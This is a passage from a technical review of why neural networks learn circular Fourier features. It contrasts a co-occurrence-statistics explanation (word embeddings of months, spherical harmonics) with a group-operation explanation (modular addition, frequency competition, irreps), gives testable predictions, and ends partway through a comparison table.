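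The idea comes from earlier work on analogies. In word2vec embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen", and this remains true after researchers remove all the word pairs in the analogy from the corpus. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this with a model of word co-occurrence whose hidden variables are yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a word is royal. Karkada and colleagues combine the two models and show that, if season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the eigenvectors for season are at right angles to those for the attributes, so the attributes leave the circle intact.

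### Other finite groups and the sphere

Storan and colleagues turn the eigenvectors from the previous section, which consist of entries of the irreps' matrices, into a version of Proposition 1 for every finite group. M* must be invariant under the group, and the words must match its members one to one, as the months match the twelve shifts. For a group of size n and an irrep ρ of d × d matrices, the word for group element g has the coordinates

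√(λd/n) ρ(g)ₐₛ,

where ρ(g)ₐₛ is the entry in row a and column s of the matrix, in a suitable basis, and λ is the eigenvalue for that column. For a cyclic group, this reduces to the circles of Proposition 1.

A second theorem covers words that correspond to points on a sphere, such as the names of stars. The points of a sphere don't match the rotations one to one, because many rotations take one given point to another. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points, the coordinates are √c_ℓ times the spherical harmonics of degree ℓ, which play the role on a sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle. There are 2ℓ + 1 of them for each degree. Their strength is

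c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t)P_ℓ(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1,

where t is the cosine of the angle and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial, the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the ordinary x, y and z coordinates, so they place the words on a sphere. If C(t) = t, this sphere is the whole embedding, because c₁ is 1/3 and all the others are zero. Most other kernels also add harmonics of higher degree, as most kernels on a cycle add ripples to the circle. The theorem describes a continuous sphere, so its predictions for a finite list of stars are approximate.

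### Assumptions that could fail

Proposition 1 in its simple form assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half of them are negative. Even the seasonal example has some, because the logarithm of 1 + 0.32 cos Δ has a coefficient of about −0.027 at the second frequency, compared with 0.329 at the first.

Karkada and colleagues repair the proof by using the two vectors that word2vec learns for each word, one as the central word and one as context. The two can have opposite signs along a direction with a negative eigenvalue. The central-word vectors then have amplitude √|λ|, and the waves remain if the positive and negative parts of M* each depend only on distance. Calculating the exact radii now requires the eigenvectors of the table for the whole vocabulary, but they instead fit the kernel to the months' own scores. This predicts the relative sizes of the circles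 well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

Proposition 1 also requires an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly, which would take thousands for a normal vocabulary. The latent-variable model avoids this requirement but makes idealised assumptions of its own, such as an even spread of seasonal words through the year. If seasonal words clustered around Christmas, the table for the whole vocabulary would no longer be circulant.

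When items are unevenly spaced, the eigenvectors also aren't exact waves, even if co-occurrence depends only on distance. American states, for example, don't form a regular grid, so Karkada and colleagues compute the states' eigenvectors numerically. They expect the strongest ones still to vary slowly across the map.

The main limitation for language models is that the proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers. A word embedding gives each word a single vector, while a transformer's representation of a word depends on the context. Karkada and colleagues expect the results to carry over because other researchers have found that language models learn correlations between pairs of words before more complex ones.

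Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, partly explain this order. They analyse how token embeddings change during training in networks with self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different words. When the initial weights are small, the statistics that link a token directly to the correct output have the most influence early in training. Statistics that also involve other tokens in the context have little effect at first, because their contribution is multiplied by the small embeddings more times. They also find cyclic relations among weekdays in the statistics of real text, so a transformer could plausibly form its circles early from simple statistics. The analysis gives less support to the claim that those statistics determine the final embedding, because under its conditions the more complex statistics have the largest effect late in training.

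*Beyond Co-occurence* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Long passages of text rarely repeat, so each long context in the training data usually has only one next word. Different contexts share no next words, so a table of contexts against next words does not show that any two are similar. Language models still learn that "red" is more like "blue" than like "circle". A theory of transformers would have to explain how they find such similarities, which the theorem about M* does not do.

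### Testable predictions

The theory predicts the relative radii of the circles from the corpus alone. To calculate them, we count how often the months co-occur, average the scores at each distance and take the Fourier transform. The relative radii are the square roots of the resulting coefficients. If the scores depended only on distance but the radii measured in the embedding had different proportions, the theory would be wrong about what training does with the table.

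A smoothly decaying kernel, such as the exponential, should also make the slow waves strongest, so the strongest circle should have frequency 1 and place neighbouring months next to each other. If the strongest circle had frequency 5, the kernel would need an unusual shape, which we could look for in the co-occurrence counts.

The slow waves should appear first during training as well. Karkada and colleagues (2025) show that a direction with eigenvalue λ emerges after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s² is its initial variance. With s² = 0.0001 and the eigenvalues from the σ = 1 example, frequency 2 takes about three times as long as frequency 1, and frequency 3 about six times as long.

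Finally, every training run on the same corpus should learn the same frequencies. The random starting weights affect how the embedding is rotated, but M* determines which waves it contains and how large they are. Two runs should learn different frequencies only if two frequencies have almost equal eigenvalues and the embedding has room for just one of them.

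## What the group-operation explanation derives and predicts

A complete table for addition modulo p contains every pair of inputs exactly once, so uneven pair counts can't explain why a network trained on the whole table develops Fourier features. Under the group-operation explanation, the features come from what the network has to compute and from how training changes its weights.

### Adding with waves

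For any prime p and any frequency k from 1 to p − 1,

(a + b) mod p = the value of c that maximises cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, so cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) equals 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. Since p is prime and doesn't divide k, this happens only when c is the right answer. A network can therefore add by scoring each possible answer c with this cosine and choosing the one with the highest score.

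With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong answers. For p = 23 and k = 1, it scores 1 and the numbers on either side score 0.963. Averaging the cosines for k = 1 and k = 5 lowers the highest score among wrong answers to 0.583, because the numbers that score well at one frequency mostly score badly at the other. Averaging all eleven distinct frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score, −0.045.

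A network with two layers of weights can produce these cosines. It receives each number as a one-hot input, a list of p values with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two one-hot inputs are equally far apart, so the encoding contains no information about the numbers' order. Each neuron has a weight u(a) for each first input a, v(b) for each second input b and w(c) for each answer c. The neuron applies an activation function to u(a) + v(b), multiplies the result by w(c) and adds the product to the score for c.

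Suppose that the activation function squares its input and that the weights are waves of one frequency. Writing ω for 2πk/p, let u(a) = cos(ωa + φ), v(b) = cos(ωb + φ) and w(c) = cos(ωc + ψ). If ψ = 2φ, the neuron adds this to the score for c:

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first cosine in the brackets peaks at the right answer because ψ = 2φ, a condition called phase alignment. Otherwise it would be cos(ω(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ), which peaks somewhere else. For p = 23 and k = 1, a mismatch of 90 degrees moves the peak by almost six places. When the two inputs have different phases, those phases must add up to ψ.

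The other two cosines in the brackets depend on φ, so they cancel when the network has many neurons with evenly spread phases. The factor in front doesn't cancel, and it is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the midpoint used by the Pizza procedure is close to the centre. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the total score when a network uses every frequency equally and the phases cancel exactly. Apart from a constant, the right answer gets p/2, while 2a and 2b each get p/4. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the network would give 8 the highest score, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10.

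### The largest margin

These formulas show that a network can add using waves, but other weights also work. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed a network that gets every sum right although its weights mix many frequencies. They proved that such a network has a smaller margin than one whose neurons each use a single frequency.

The margin for a pair of inputs is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, and the margin of a network is its smallest margin over all pairs. Multiplying every weight by ten would raise the margin without changing any answer, so we compare networks whose weights have the same total size. This comparison matters for training because, when the penalty on large weights is very weak, the best solution is close to the one with the largest margin.

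For a neuron with a squaring activation, the average margin over all pairs is proportional to

Σ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j), where the sum runs over the non-zero frequencies j,

and û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's weights. Each term is a product of three coefficients, but the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. It therefore pays to put everything into one frequency. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each coefficient falls to 71% of its former size and each product to 35%, so the two frequencies together achieve only 71% of what one would. The products also add up best when their phases align.

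The theorem applies to networks with a squaring activation and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 88 for p = 23. Every network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron, aligned phases and at least one neuron for each frequency. Weight size is measured by the sum of the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary regularisation uses the sum of their squares.

When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks with this penalty on addition modulo 71, almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With an ordinary penalty and the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. The theorem describes the best solution but does not show that gradient descent reaches it. It also does not cover transformers, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained kept only a few frequencies.

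### Growth from small weights

*Alternating Gradient Flows* analyzes training itself, for networks whose weights start close to zero. Such a network initially outputs almost nothing, so its neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron changes direction in a way that increases its utility, which is the average match between the neuron's output and the part of the correct output that the network does not yet produce. For one-hot inputs, this utility is proportional to the same sum of triple products that appears in the margin calculation. Its only maxima are waves of a single frequency with aligned phases.

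An aligned neuron grows slowly and then suddenly becomes large enough to affect the output. The loss (the error that training reduces) stays flat during the slow growth and then drops sharply. Once at least six neurons have fitted a frequency, they can remove it completely from the remaining error, and the other neurons align with the frequencies that are left. The mathematical analysis assumes that these groups of neurons become active together. There is also no general proof that real training converges to this alternating process as the starting weights shrink, although simulations of the two agree closely.

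With one-hot inputs, every frequency has the same maximum utility, so the task doesn't favor frequency 3 over frequency 8. The theory explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency, but not which one. He et al. traced the neuron's final frequency to its random starting weights.

### Competition between frequencies

Random starting weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues track three quantities for each frequency in a neuron, namely the size α of its input wave, the size β of its output wave and the phase mismatch D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, a squaring activation gives these rates of change:

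- α changes at the rate 2pαβ cos D.
- β changes at the rate pα² cos D.
- D changes at the rate −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

No equation for one frequency contains the α, β or D of another. Under the last equation, the phases move towards alignment, and under the first two, a frequency grows faster as it becomes better aligned and larger. A small early lead therefore becomes a large one. If two aligned frequencies have α² = 2β² and one starts 10% larger, the smaller grows only tenfold in the time the larger grows a hundredfold, and the ratio between them rises from 1.1 to 11.

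He et al. call this a lottery, with each frequency's starting size and phase mismatch as its ticket. They prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest starting mismatch comes to dominate with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

The main experiment trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. Every neuron ended with close to a single frequency in both its input and output weights, and together the neurons covered all eleven frequencies. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle. Amplitudes were similar across neurons.

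He and colleagues then changed the trained network's activation function without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the rate of random guessing, when they replaced it with the identity function or cubing. ReLU is half the identity function plus half the absolute value, so the network appears to have relied on the absolute-value half. This supports using squaring in the theory, even though they found that training with it was often unstable because a few neurons grew much faster than the rest.

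They also measured how much the variety of frequencies helps, using networks of 128 neurons whose weights they set by hand, with the same total weight size in each network.

| Frequencies in use | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

The spread of phases also matters. When the network used all eleven frequencies but its phases covered only a fifth of the circle, its loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from assigning every answer the same probability.

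In another experiment, the network trained on 75% of the sums with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. It first memorised the training sums. At that stage it also got about 70% of the held-out sums right, but only those whose reversed sum was in the training data, because it treated a + b and b + a alike. Each neuron already had a dominant frequency, along with noise at other frequencies. The network learned the remaining sums as weight decay removed the noise. The competition between frequencies thus began during memorisation, and a dominant frequency in each neuron wasn't enough for the network to generalise.

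### Any finite group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the result to every finite group. The network again has a squaring activation and one-hot inputs, and trains on the group's complete multiplication table. While its outputs are small, training increases an "energy" that is a sum of triple products, with one term per irrep instead of one per frequency.

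The proof lists all the points at which this process could stop. Random starting weights have probability zero of leading to the points that mix several irreps, because those points are unstable. The same is true of the other unwanted points, which can be reached only from an exceptional set of starting weights. Every neuron therefore ends with one irrep, together with its complex conjugate where the two differ. For an irrep made of matrices, the neuron's Fourier coefficients are also matrices, and training reduces each to rank one.

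For abelian groups of odd size, the theorem also gives the proportion of neurons at each frequency. A neuron whose starting weights point in a uniformly random direction is equally likely to end with any of the non-trivial irreps, and its phase is equally likely to be any angle. In a very wide network, the neurons therefore spread evenly over all the frequencies, and the network gets every answer right. In the experiment with 1,024 neurons and addition modulo 15, an even spread would give each of the seven pairs of conjugate frequencies about 146 neurons, and the observed numbers were nearly equal.

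Frequencies 1 and 3 are equally likely because random weights contain both in equal amounts on average and the equations amplify both in the same way. Relabelling the numbers can't account for this, since no relabelling that preserves addition modulo 15 exchanges the two frequencies. The result covers a seven-day cycle but not a twelve-month one, because a cycle of even length has an alternating wave that is its own conjugate and needs a separate analysis.

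In non-abelian groups, the neurons spread unevenly across irreps. An irrep with larger matrices has more entries, so random initial weights usually contain more of it. In an experiment on the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, the larger irreps ended up with more of the neurons, even though a neuron can reach a higher energy with a smaller irrep.

### The encoding sets the order

One-hot inputs treat all frequencies alike, but other encodings do not. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the encoding itself has structure. The encoding starts from a list x of n values, where n is the size of the group. For a cyclic group, shifting the list by a places encodes the number a, and the network has to output the list that encodes the correct answer. One-hot encoding is the special case in which x contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

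The task is to combine a sequence of m group members, so addition of two numbers is the case m = 2. No linear network can do this, whatever the group, if the values in x are not all zero and average to zero. Marchetti and colleagues analyse a network with two layers of weights, a polynomial activation of degree m and starting weights close to zero. They prove that it learns one irrep at a time, together with its conjugate, and that the next irrep is always the remaining one with the largest value of

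‖x̂[ρ]‖^(m+1) / (C_ρ d_ρ)^((m−1)/2).

Here x̂[ρ] is the Fourier coefficient of the encoding at the irrep ρ, which consists of d × d matrices, and ‖·‖ is the coefficient's size (for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). C is 1 if ρ is its own conjugate and 2 otherwise.

On a cycle of odd length, the denominator is the same for every frequency, so the network learns the frequencies in order of their strength in the encoding. The exponent is m + 1 because each of the m inputs contributes one factor of x̂ and the output contributes another. A frequency that is twice as strong in the encoding has 8 times the utility when the network adds two numbers, and 64 times when it adds five.

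An experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* shows this order. A network with 18 neurons learned addition modulo 20. Its encoding was a sum of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the frequencies in that order. According to the theory, each drop in the loss is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so frequency 1 accounts for 76% of the initial loss, frequency 3 for 19% and frequency 5 for 5%. The network didn't need any other frequencies, because the encoding didn't contain them.

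The group therefore determines which features are possible, and the encoding determines which of them the network must learn and when it learns them. This means statistics matter even in a network that only computes a group operation. The inner product of the codes for two numbers depends only on the distance between them, so these inner products form a table like the co-occurrence table for months, with the squared coefficients |x̂[k]|² as its eigenvalues. The theory implies that a network trained to add, using fixed codes whose inner products matched the exponential kernel from the previous section, would learn the slowest wave first, although addition itself gives that wave no priority.

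The size of the irreps also matters in non-abelian groups. With a one-hot encoding, all the coefficients have the same size, so the formula gives smaller irreps higher utility. For the triangle group, the non-trivial 1 × 1 irrep has 1.4 times the utility of the 2 × 2 irrep when m = 2, and 4 times when m = 5. This is compatible with the finding that larger irreps end up with more neurons, because utility concerns the order in which the network learns the irreps, not how many neurons each has at the end. The two analyses also make different assumptions about how neurons align before they grow.

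A network of this kind needs many more neurons as the sequence gets longer. Squaring the sum of two inputs gives their product plus unwanted terms, which other neurons have to cancel, as in z₁z₂ = ¼[(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]. For a sequence of m numbers on a cycle of n items, the construction by Marchetti and colleagues needs (m + 1)2^(m−1) neurons for each of the ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies. With n = 23, that is 66 neurons for two numbers and 1,056 for five. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width that networks needed to learn the task grew in line with this formula.

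Deeper networks can avoid this growth by combining two members at a time. A recurrent network, which processes the sequence step by step, can do this with a fixed number of neurons. A network with several layers can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, so it needs only about log₂ m layers. Marchetti and colleagues show that suitable weights exist for both, but not that training finds them. They did observe recurrent networks learning the irreps one at a time.

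The proof assumes that no two irreps have the same value in the formula, so it doesn't cover one-hot inputs on an odd cycle, where all the frequencies have the same value.

### A single neuron can fail

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that modular addition doesn't force every neuron towards one frequency. Unlike the proofs for squaring activations, the counterexample uses a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the full addition table for a prime p of at least 5.

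In the counterexample, the neuron starts with a positive input only for the pair 0 + 0, and its output weight for the answer 0 is lower than its other output weights. When active, it therefore lowers the score of the correct answer relative to the others. Training lowers the neuron's input until ReLU outputs zero for every pair. The neuron then has no effect on the loss, so its weights stop changing.

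The final weights have one value at 0 and another at all the other numbers. Such a spike contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies equally, so each has a share of 2/(p − 1), which is a half for p = 5 and less than 2% for p = 113. The same kind of failure occurs from all starting weights close enough to these, so it has a positive probability when the starting weights are random.

An appendix, which Memana adapted from a draft by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, gives an example in which the neuron stays active. The neuron memorises one entry of the table and its weights grow without limit, but their direction again approaches an equal mixture of all frequencies. The appendix also shows that a neuron can die under ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size.

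These results refute the claim that training on modular addition always drives an active neuron to a single frequency, but they don't contradict the theorems about wide networks. The margin theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and the proofs about training dynamics use a squaring activation, which isn't flat over any range of inputs. Memana's examples depend on the flat half of ReLU. They don't show what happens with softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, or with the Adam optimizer.

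The failure could still be rare even though its probability is positive. With ordinary random weights, about half of the p² pairs give the neuron a positive input, whereas the first counterexample requires a negative input for all but one pair. The single-frequency pattern appeared in all 512 ReLU neurons studied by He and colleagues. If a few neurons in a wide network died, they would add nothing to its scores, and the others could still do the addition.

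### Testable predictions

In a wide network trained on modular addition, most neurons should each have one dominant frequency, the same in their input and output weights. For p = 23, random weights would put about 27% of their power at their strongest frequency on average, so a share of 90% or more would be clear evidence that training had concentrated the power there. ReLU neurons should fall short of 100%. He et al. calculate that ReLU also pushes a neuron's weights towards multiples of its main frequency, in amounts that fall with the square of the multiple.

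If we fit a wave to each set of a neuron's weights, the two input phases should also add up to the output phase. If the phases were unrelated, the mismatch would average 90 degrees. This is a stricter test than checking for waves, because a network could contain perfect sines and cosines whose phases gave the wrong sums.

Finally, with one-hot inputs, a neuron's frequency should change with the random seed that sets the starting weights. For p = 23, the same neuron should have the same frequency in two runs about one time in eleven. We should also be able to predict each neuron's frequency before training from the sizes and phase mismatches of the waves in its starting weights.

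The set of frequencies in the whole network needn't change in this way. With 512 neurons, all eleven frequencies should appear in almost every run. If a network had only 20 neurons and each settled on a frequency independently, one or two frequencies would typically be missing, and the missing ones would differ between runs. An encoding that strongly favours some frequencies should remove much of this variation, because the network would learn the strongest frequencies first whatever the seed.

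## Where the two explanations make different predictions

A complete addition table contains every pair of inputs equally often, but a network also trains on the answers, so a circle could come from some inputs appearing with some answers more often than with others. The table for addition modulo 3 is small enough to check for this by hand.

### Pair counts and triple counts

| First number (a) | Second number (b) | Answer (c) |
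|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

If we choose any two columns and a value for each, exactly one row matches. For example, only the row 1, 2, 0 has 1 as its first number and 0 as its answer. The same holds for every size n, because any two of the three numbers determine the third.

Each value appears in a third of every column, and each pair of values appears in a ninth of the rows, which is the chance rate. The numerator of M* is therefore zero for every pair, so every entry of M* is zero. Every list of numbers is an eigenvector of such a table, so compressing it gives no reason to prefer waves. Using separate symbols for the three columns gives no reason either, because the scores then depend only on which columns the two symbols come from. Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of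 months partly to indirect associations through other seasonal words, but an addition table has no other words to provide such associations.

The structure appears once we fix one of the numbers. In the three rows with a = 1, the answers are 1, 2 and 0 for b = 0, 1 and 2. This map from b to the answer is a shift by one place, and its eigenvectors are the characters. Fixing a = 2 gives a shift by two places, with the same eigenvectors. The triple counts contain this information, since nine of the 27 possible triples occur once and the other 18 never occur.

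We might try to rescue the co-occurrence explanation by treating b and c together as the context of a. The number 0 then has the contexts (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), while 1 has (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). No two numbers share a context, so all of them are equally dissimilar and every pattern ties again. The waves emerge only if we keep the three columns separate and write the table as a sum of products:

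(1/n) Σ χₖ(a)χₖ(b)χₖ(−c), where the sum runs over k = 0, …, n − 1.

This sum is 1 when c = a + b and 0 otherwise. Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables implies that no other sum of n such products gives the same table, apart from reordering the products and rescaling their factors. A neuron that squares its input can produce such products, since w(c)(u(a) + v(b))² contains the term 2u(a)v(b)w(c).

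### How triple counts enter the gradient

Wang and colleagues derive how these counts affect training in the same two-layer network, with weights u, v and w. They expand the gradient for small weights, and the coefficients are conditional probabilities in the training data, which they call probability signatures. The pairwise signatures are the probabilities of each answer, and of each second input, given a = x. The third-order signature is the joint probability P(b, c | a = x).

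When the weights are small, the largest term in the gradient for u(x) is proportional to

Σ w(c)[P(c | a = x) − 1/p], where the sum runs over the answers c.

It contains only one weight per product, so uneven counts of inputs with answers would dominate early training. In a complete addition table, all answers are equally likely for every x, and the term is zero. The signature for the second input is uniform too. What remains, up to smaller terms, is

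rate of change of u(x) = κ[Σ P(b, c | a = x)v(b)w(c) − v̄w̄] − λu(x).

Here κ is proportional to the activation's second derivative at zero, v̄ and w̄ are averages, and λ is the strength of weight decay. For addition, P(b, c | a = x) is 1/p when c = x + b and 0 otherwise, so the third-order signature is 1/p times the matrix that shifts by x places. Wang et al. find the characters as the common eigenvectors of all these shift matrices, whereas He et al. had decomposed the weights into waves from the start.

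The sum in the equation is now the average of v(b)w(x + b) over all b. If v and w are waves of different frequencies, this average is zero. If they have the same frequency, with v(b) = cos(ωb + φ) and w(c) = cos(ωc + ψ), the average is ½cos(ωx + ψ − φ). Training thus pushes u towards a wave of that frequency with phase ψ − φ. The two input phases, ψ − φ and φ, then add up to the output phase ψ, which is the condition for phase alignment.

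In terms of Fourier coefficients, with a star for the complex conjugate, each non-zero frequency k follows its own equations:

- ûₖ changes at the rate Cŵₖv̂ₖ* − λûₖ.
- v̂ₖ changes at the rate Cŵₖûₖ* − λv̂ₖ.
- ŵₖ changes at the rate Cûₖv̂ₖ − λŵₖ.

Weight decay sets a threshold below which a frequency cannot grow. If all three coefficients are aligned and have size s, the drive is Cs² and the decay is λs, so the frequency grows only if s is greater than λ/C. If all of a neuron's frequencies start below their thresholds, its weights decay to zero.

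In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 neurons on 80% of the sums modulo 113, with random answers for a tenth of the training examples. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were concentrated at one frequency. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and got none of the held-out sums right. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0005, it generalised without memorising the random answers, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to learn.

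Wang and colleagues also ran the simplified equations and ordinary training from the same starting weights, for 50 neurons and addition modulo 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93% of them. The second derivative of tanh at zero is 0, so κ is also 0. Networks that used tanh generalised very poorly, as the theory implies. The expansion describes training while the weights are small, and they do not claim that it holds until the end of training.

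Training on part of the table makes the pair counts uneven at random. The resulting error in the gradient averages to zero over random choices of the training set, so it favours no particular wave. Uneven pair counts can still affect training, as the case of random answers shows. In a complete addition table, no two examples share both an answer and an input in the same position. If we replaced all the answers modulo 113 with random ones, about 12,700 pairs of examples would share both. Wang and colleagues use these coincidences to explain why the loss at first falls faster on randomly labelled examples than on correct sums.

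To remove the coincidences, they constructed a different kind of false answer, g(x, y), for which any two of x, y and g(x, y) still determine the third. It equals x + 5(y − x) when y − x is a square modulo 113, and x + 3(y − x) otherwise. With these answers, the false examples no longer led in every case, but only when they made up less than half the data, as the theory predicted. A network trained only on g would make a good control for the circle, because g has the same pair counts as addition but its third-order signatures are not shifts.

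### The same pair counts with a different basis

Wang and colleagues also changed the operation to XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so 5 XOR 3 is 6 (101 and 011 give 110). On the numbers 0 to 63, XOR has exactly the same pair counts as addition modulo 64. But with a fixed, XOR flips certain binary digits instead of shifting the numbers, so the third-order signatures have different common eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are the 64 characters of a group of six on/off switches. They take only the values +1 and −1 and form the Hadamard basis.

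The trained network developed neurons that each concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern, with the same dominant pattern in all three sets of its weights. As with addition, these were the neurons with large weights. The pair counts are uniform for both operations, so they can't account for the difference in basis. The addition experiments used 113 numbers, so a closer comparison would train the same network on addition modulo 64.

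### Presence-coding and value-coding

Prieto and colleagues trace the same difference to what a network has to represent. A presence-coding feature is one that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the current word is "cat". Detecting words doesn't require arranging them in a particular way, so a circle of presence-coding features depends on correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. A value-coding feature is a real number, such as an angle or a latitude, that a weighted sum of the coordinates approximates. If a network needs the sine and cosine of an angle for its calculation, plotting one against the other gives a circle even when all pairs of items co-occur equally often and the network has dimensions to spare.

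One network was trained on addition modulo 113, and another was trained to predict in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and validation data. The addition network's embeddings contained a circle, and the city network's embeddings contained a map of the cities. Linear probes fitted to some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

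| Network | Full embedding | Only value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| City directions | 98% | 93% | 22% |

The percentages are accuracies. Keeping only the value-coding directions meant replacing more than 90% of the embedding's dimensions with their averages. Both networks evidently relied on the few directions that remained.

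Modular addition is stronger evidence against pair counts than the city task. Seattle lies north-west of most American cities, so it appears unusually often with the answer "north-west". A table of how often each city appears with each direction would already sort the cities roughly by latitude and longitude. The city task therefore rules out only correlations between inputs, while modular addition also rules out correlations between inputs and answers.

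Prieto and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of structure by asking whether an arrangement reflects which features are active together. This test works when the arrangement doesn't reflect co-occurrence, as in modular addition. The arrangement of the months does, but it could also have a computational origin. The definitions also overlap. In an embedding that comes only from co-occurrence, a weighted sum of the coordinates can give the sine of a month's position, so the month circle counts as value-coding even if no calculation uses it. Removing directions from a trained network shows which ones the network uses, but not why they formed.

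### The addition table is also data

A network trained on addition receives only examples, so the addition table is as much a statistic of its training data as the counts of month names are. The derivation from probability signatures depends on this. So we can't describe the two explanations as "data" and "algorithm".

In text about months, the structure is in which items appear together, while in modular addition the inputs are paired evenly and the structure is in how the answer depends on both of them. We can change either kind of structure without changing the other. Replacing addition modulo 64 with XOR changes the answers but keeps the same input pairs. We could also keep the addition and pair nearby numbers more often than distant ones.

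The division between inputs and answers is less clear in a language model, because the model predicts each word from the words before it and then uses that word to predict later ones. A more useful distinction there is how many items a statistic involves. Text contains statistics about pairs, such as how often "February" follows "January", and statistics about three items, such as the starting month, number and answer in "four months after June is October".

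### Relabelling the numbers

As with the weekdays earlier, we can relabel the numbers without making any of the sums wrong by multiplying every number by a unit modulo n, a number that shares no factor with n except 1. The rows of the addition table change places, but the table stays the same.

This gives a prediction about training if nothing in the setup distinguishes one number from another. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) call a learning algorithm equivariant if relabelling the training and test inputs in the same way leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. They show that gradient descent on modular addition has this property when the inputs are one-hot, and use this to prove that a network can't generalise in the earliest phase of training unless it has seen a constant fraction of the addition table.

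We can use the same property to compare frequencies. If we multiply every number by a unit r and train again, the data are the same as before, so each outcome has the same probability. But a wave with frequency k in the old labels has frequency k/r in the new ones, where division is modulo n. Frequencies k and k/r must therefore be equally likely. This argument requires no analysis of the training dynamics, and it applies to networks of any depth as long as relabeling the numbers doesn't change the distribution of the random starting weights. It also holds if the training set omits some sums at random.

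When n is prime, multiplying by a unit can turn any non-zero frequency into any other, so all of them are equally likely. For n = 12, units exchange only frequencies 1 and 5, so the symmetry doesn't determine whether a network trained on addition modulo 12 is more likely to learn frequency 1 than frequency 2.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with different frequencies from a simple feedforward network and from Clock and Pizza transformers, all trained on addition modulo 59. After they relabelled the numbers so that each neuron had frequency 1, the neurons' responses looked alike. With 66 numbers, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six places, so relabelling can turn it into frequency 1 on a cycle of six but not on the full cycle. They also found that a network can have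 fewer neurons at a frequency that divides the modulus, which the symmetry allows because such a frequency isn't interchangeable with frequency 1.

Swapping the names of months can change their co-occurrence statistics even when it preserves addition modulo 12. If January is 0, multiplying by 5 swaps February with June, March with November, May with September, and August with December. The addition table stays the same, but if we made these swaps throughout Wikipedia, January would appear with June as often as it now appears with February. The strongest circle would then have frequency 5 instead of 1.

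For a kernel C on twelve items, the eigenvalues of these two frequencies satisfy

λ₁ − λ₅ = 2√3[C(1) − C(5)].

In the comparison between frequencies 1 and 5, all distances except one and five cancel, so frequency 1 is stronger exactly when adjacent months co-occur more than months five apart. Frequency 5 is stronger in the chord embeddings that Storan and colleagues computed from Bach's chorales. There, the major chords lie in the order of the circle of fifths, where neighbours are seven semitones apart. At frequency 5, a step of seven semitones is a rotation of 1,050 degrees, which is equivalent to 30 degrees backwards. The months and the major chords both form cycles of twelve, and the co-occurrence counts determine which of the two frequencies is stronger.

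### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that a network trained on a group operation receives one-hot inputs, and that the co-occurrence kernel has no ties between frequencies.

| Test | Group-operation explanation | Co-occurrence explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies across seeds | Each neuron's frequency varies; for prime sizes, all are equally likely | The same frequencies in every run on the same corpus |
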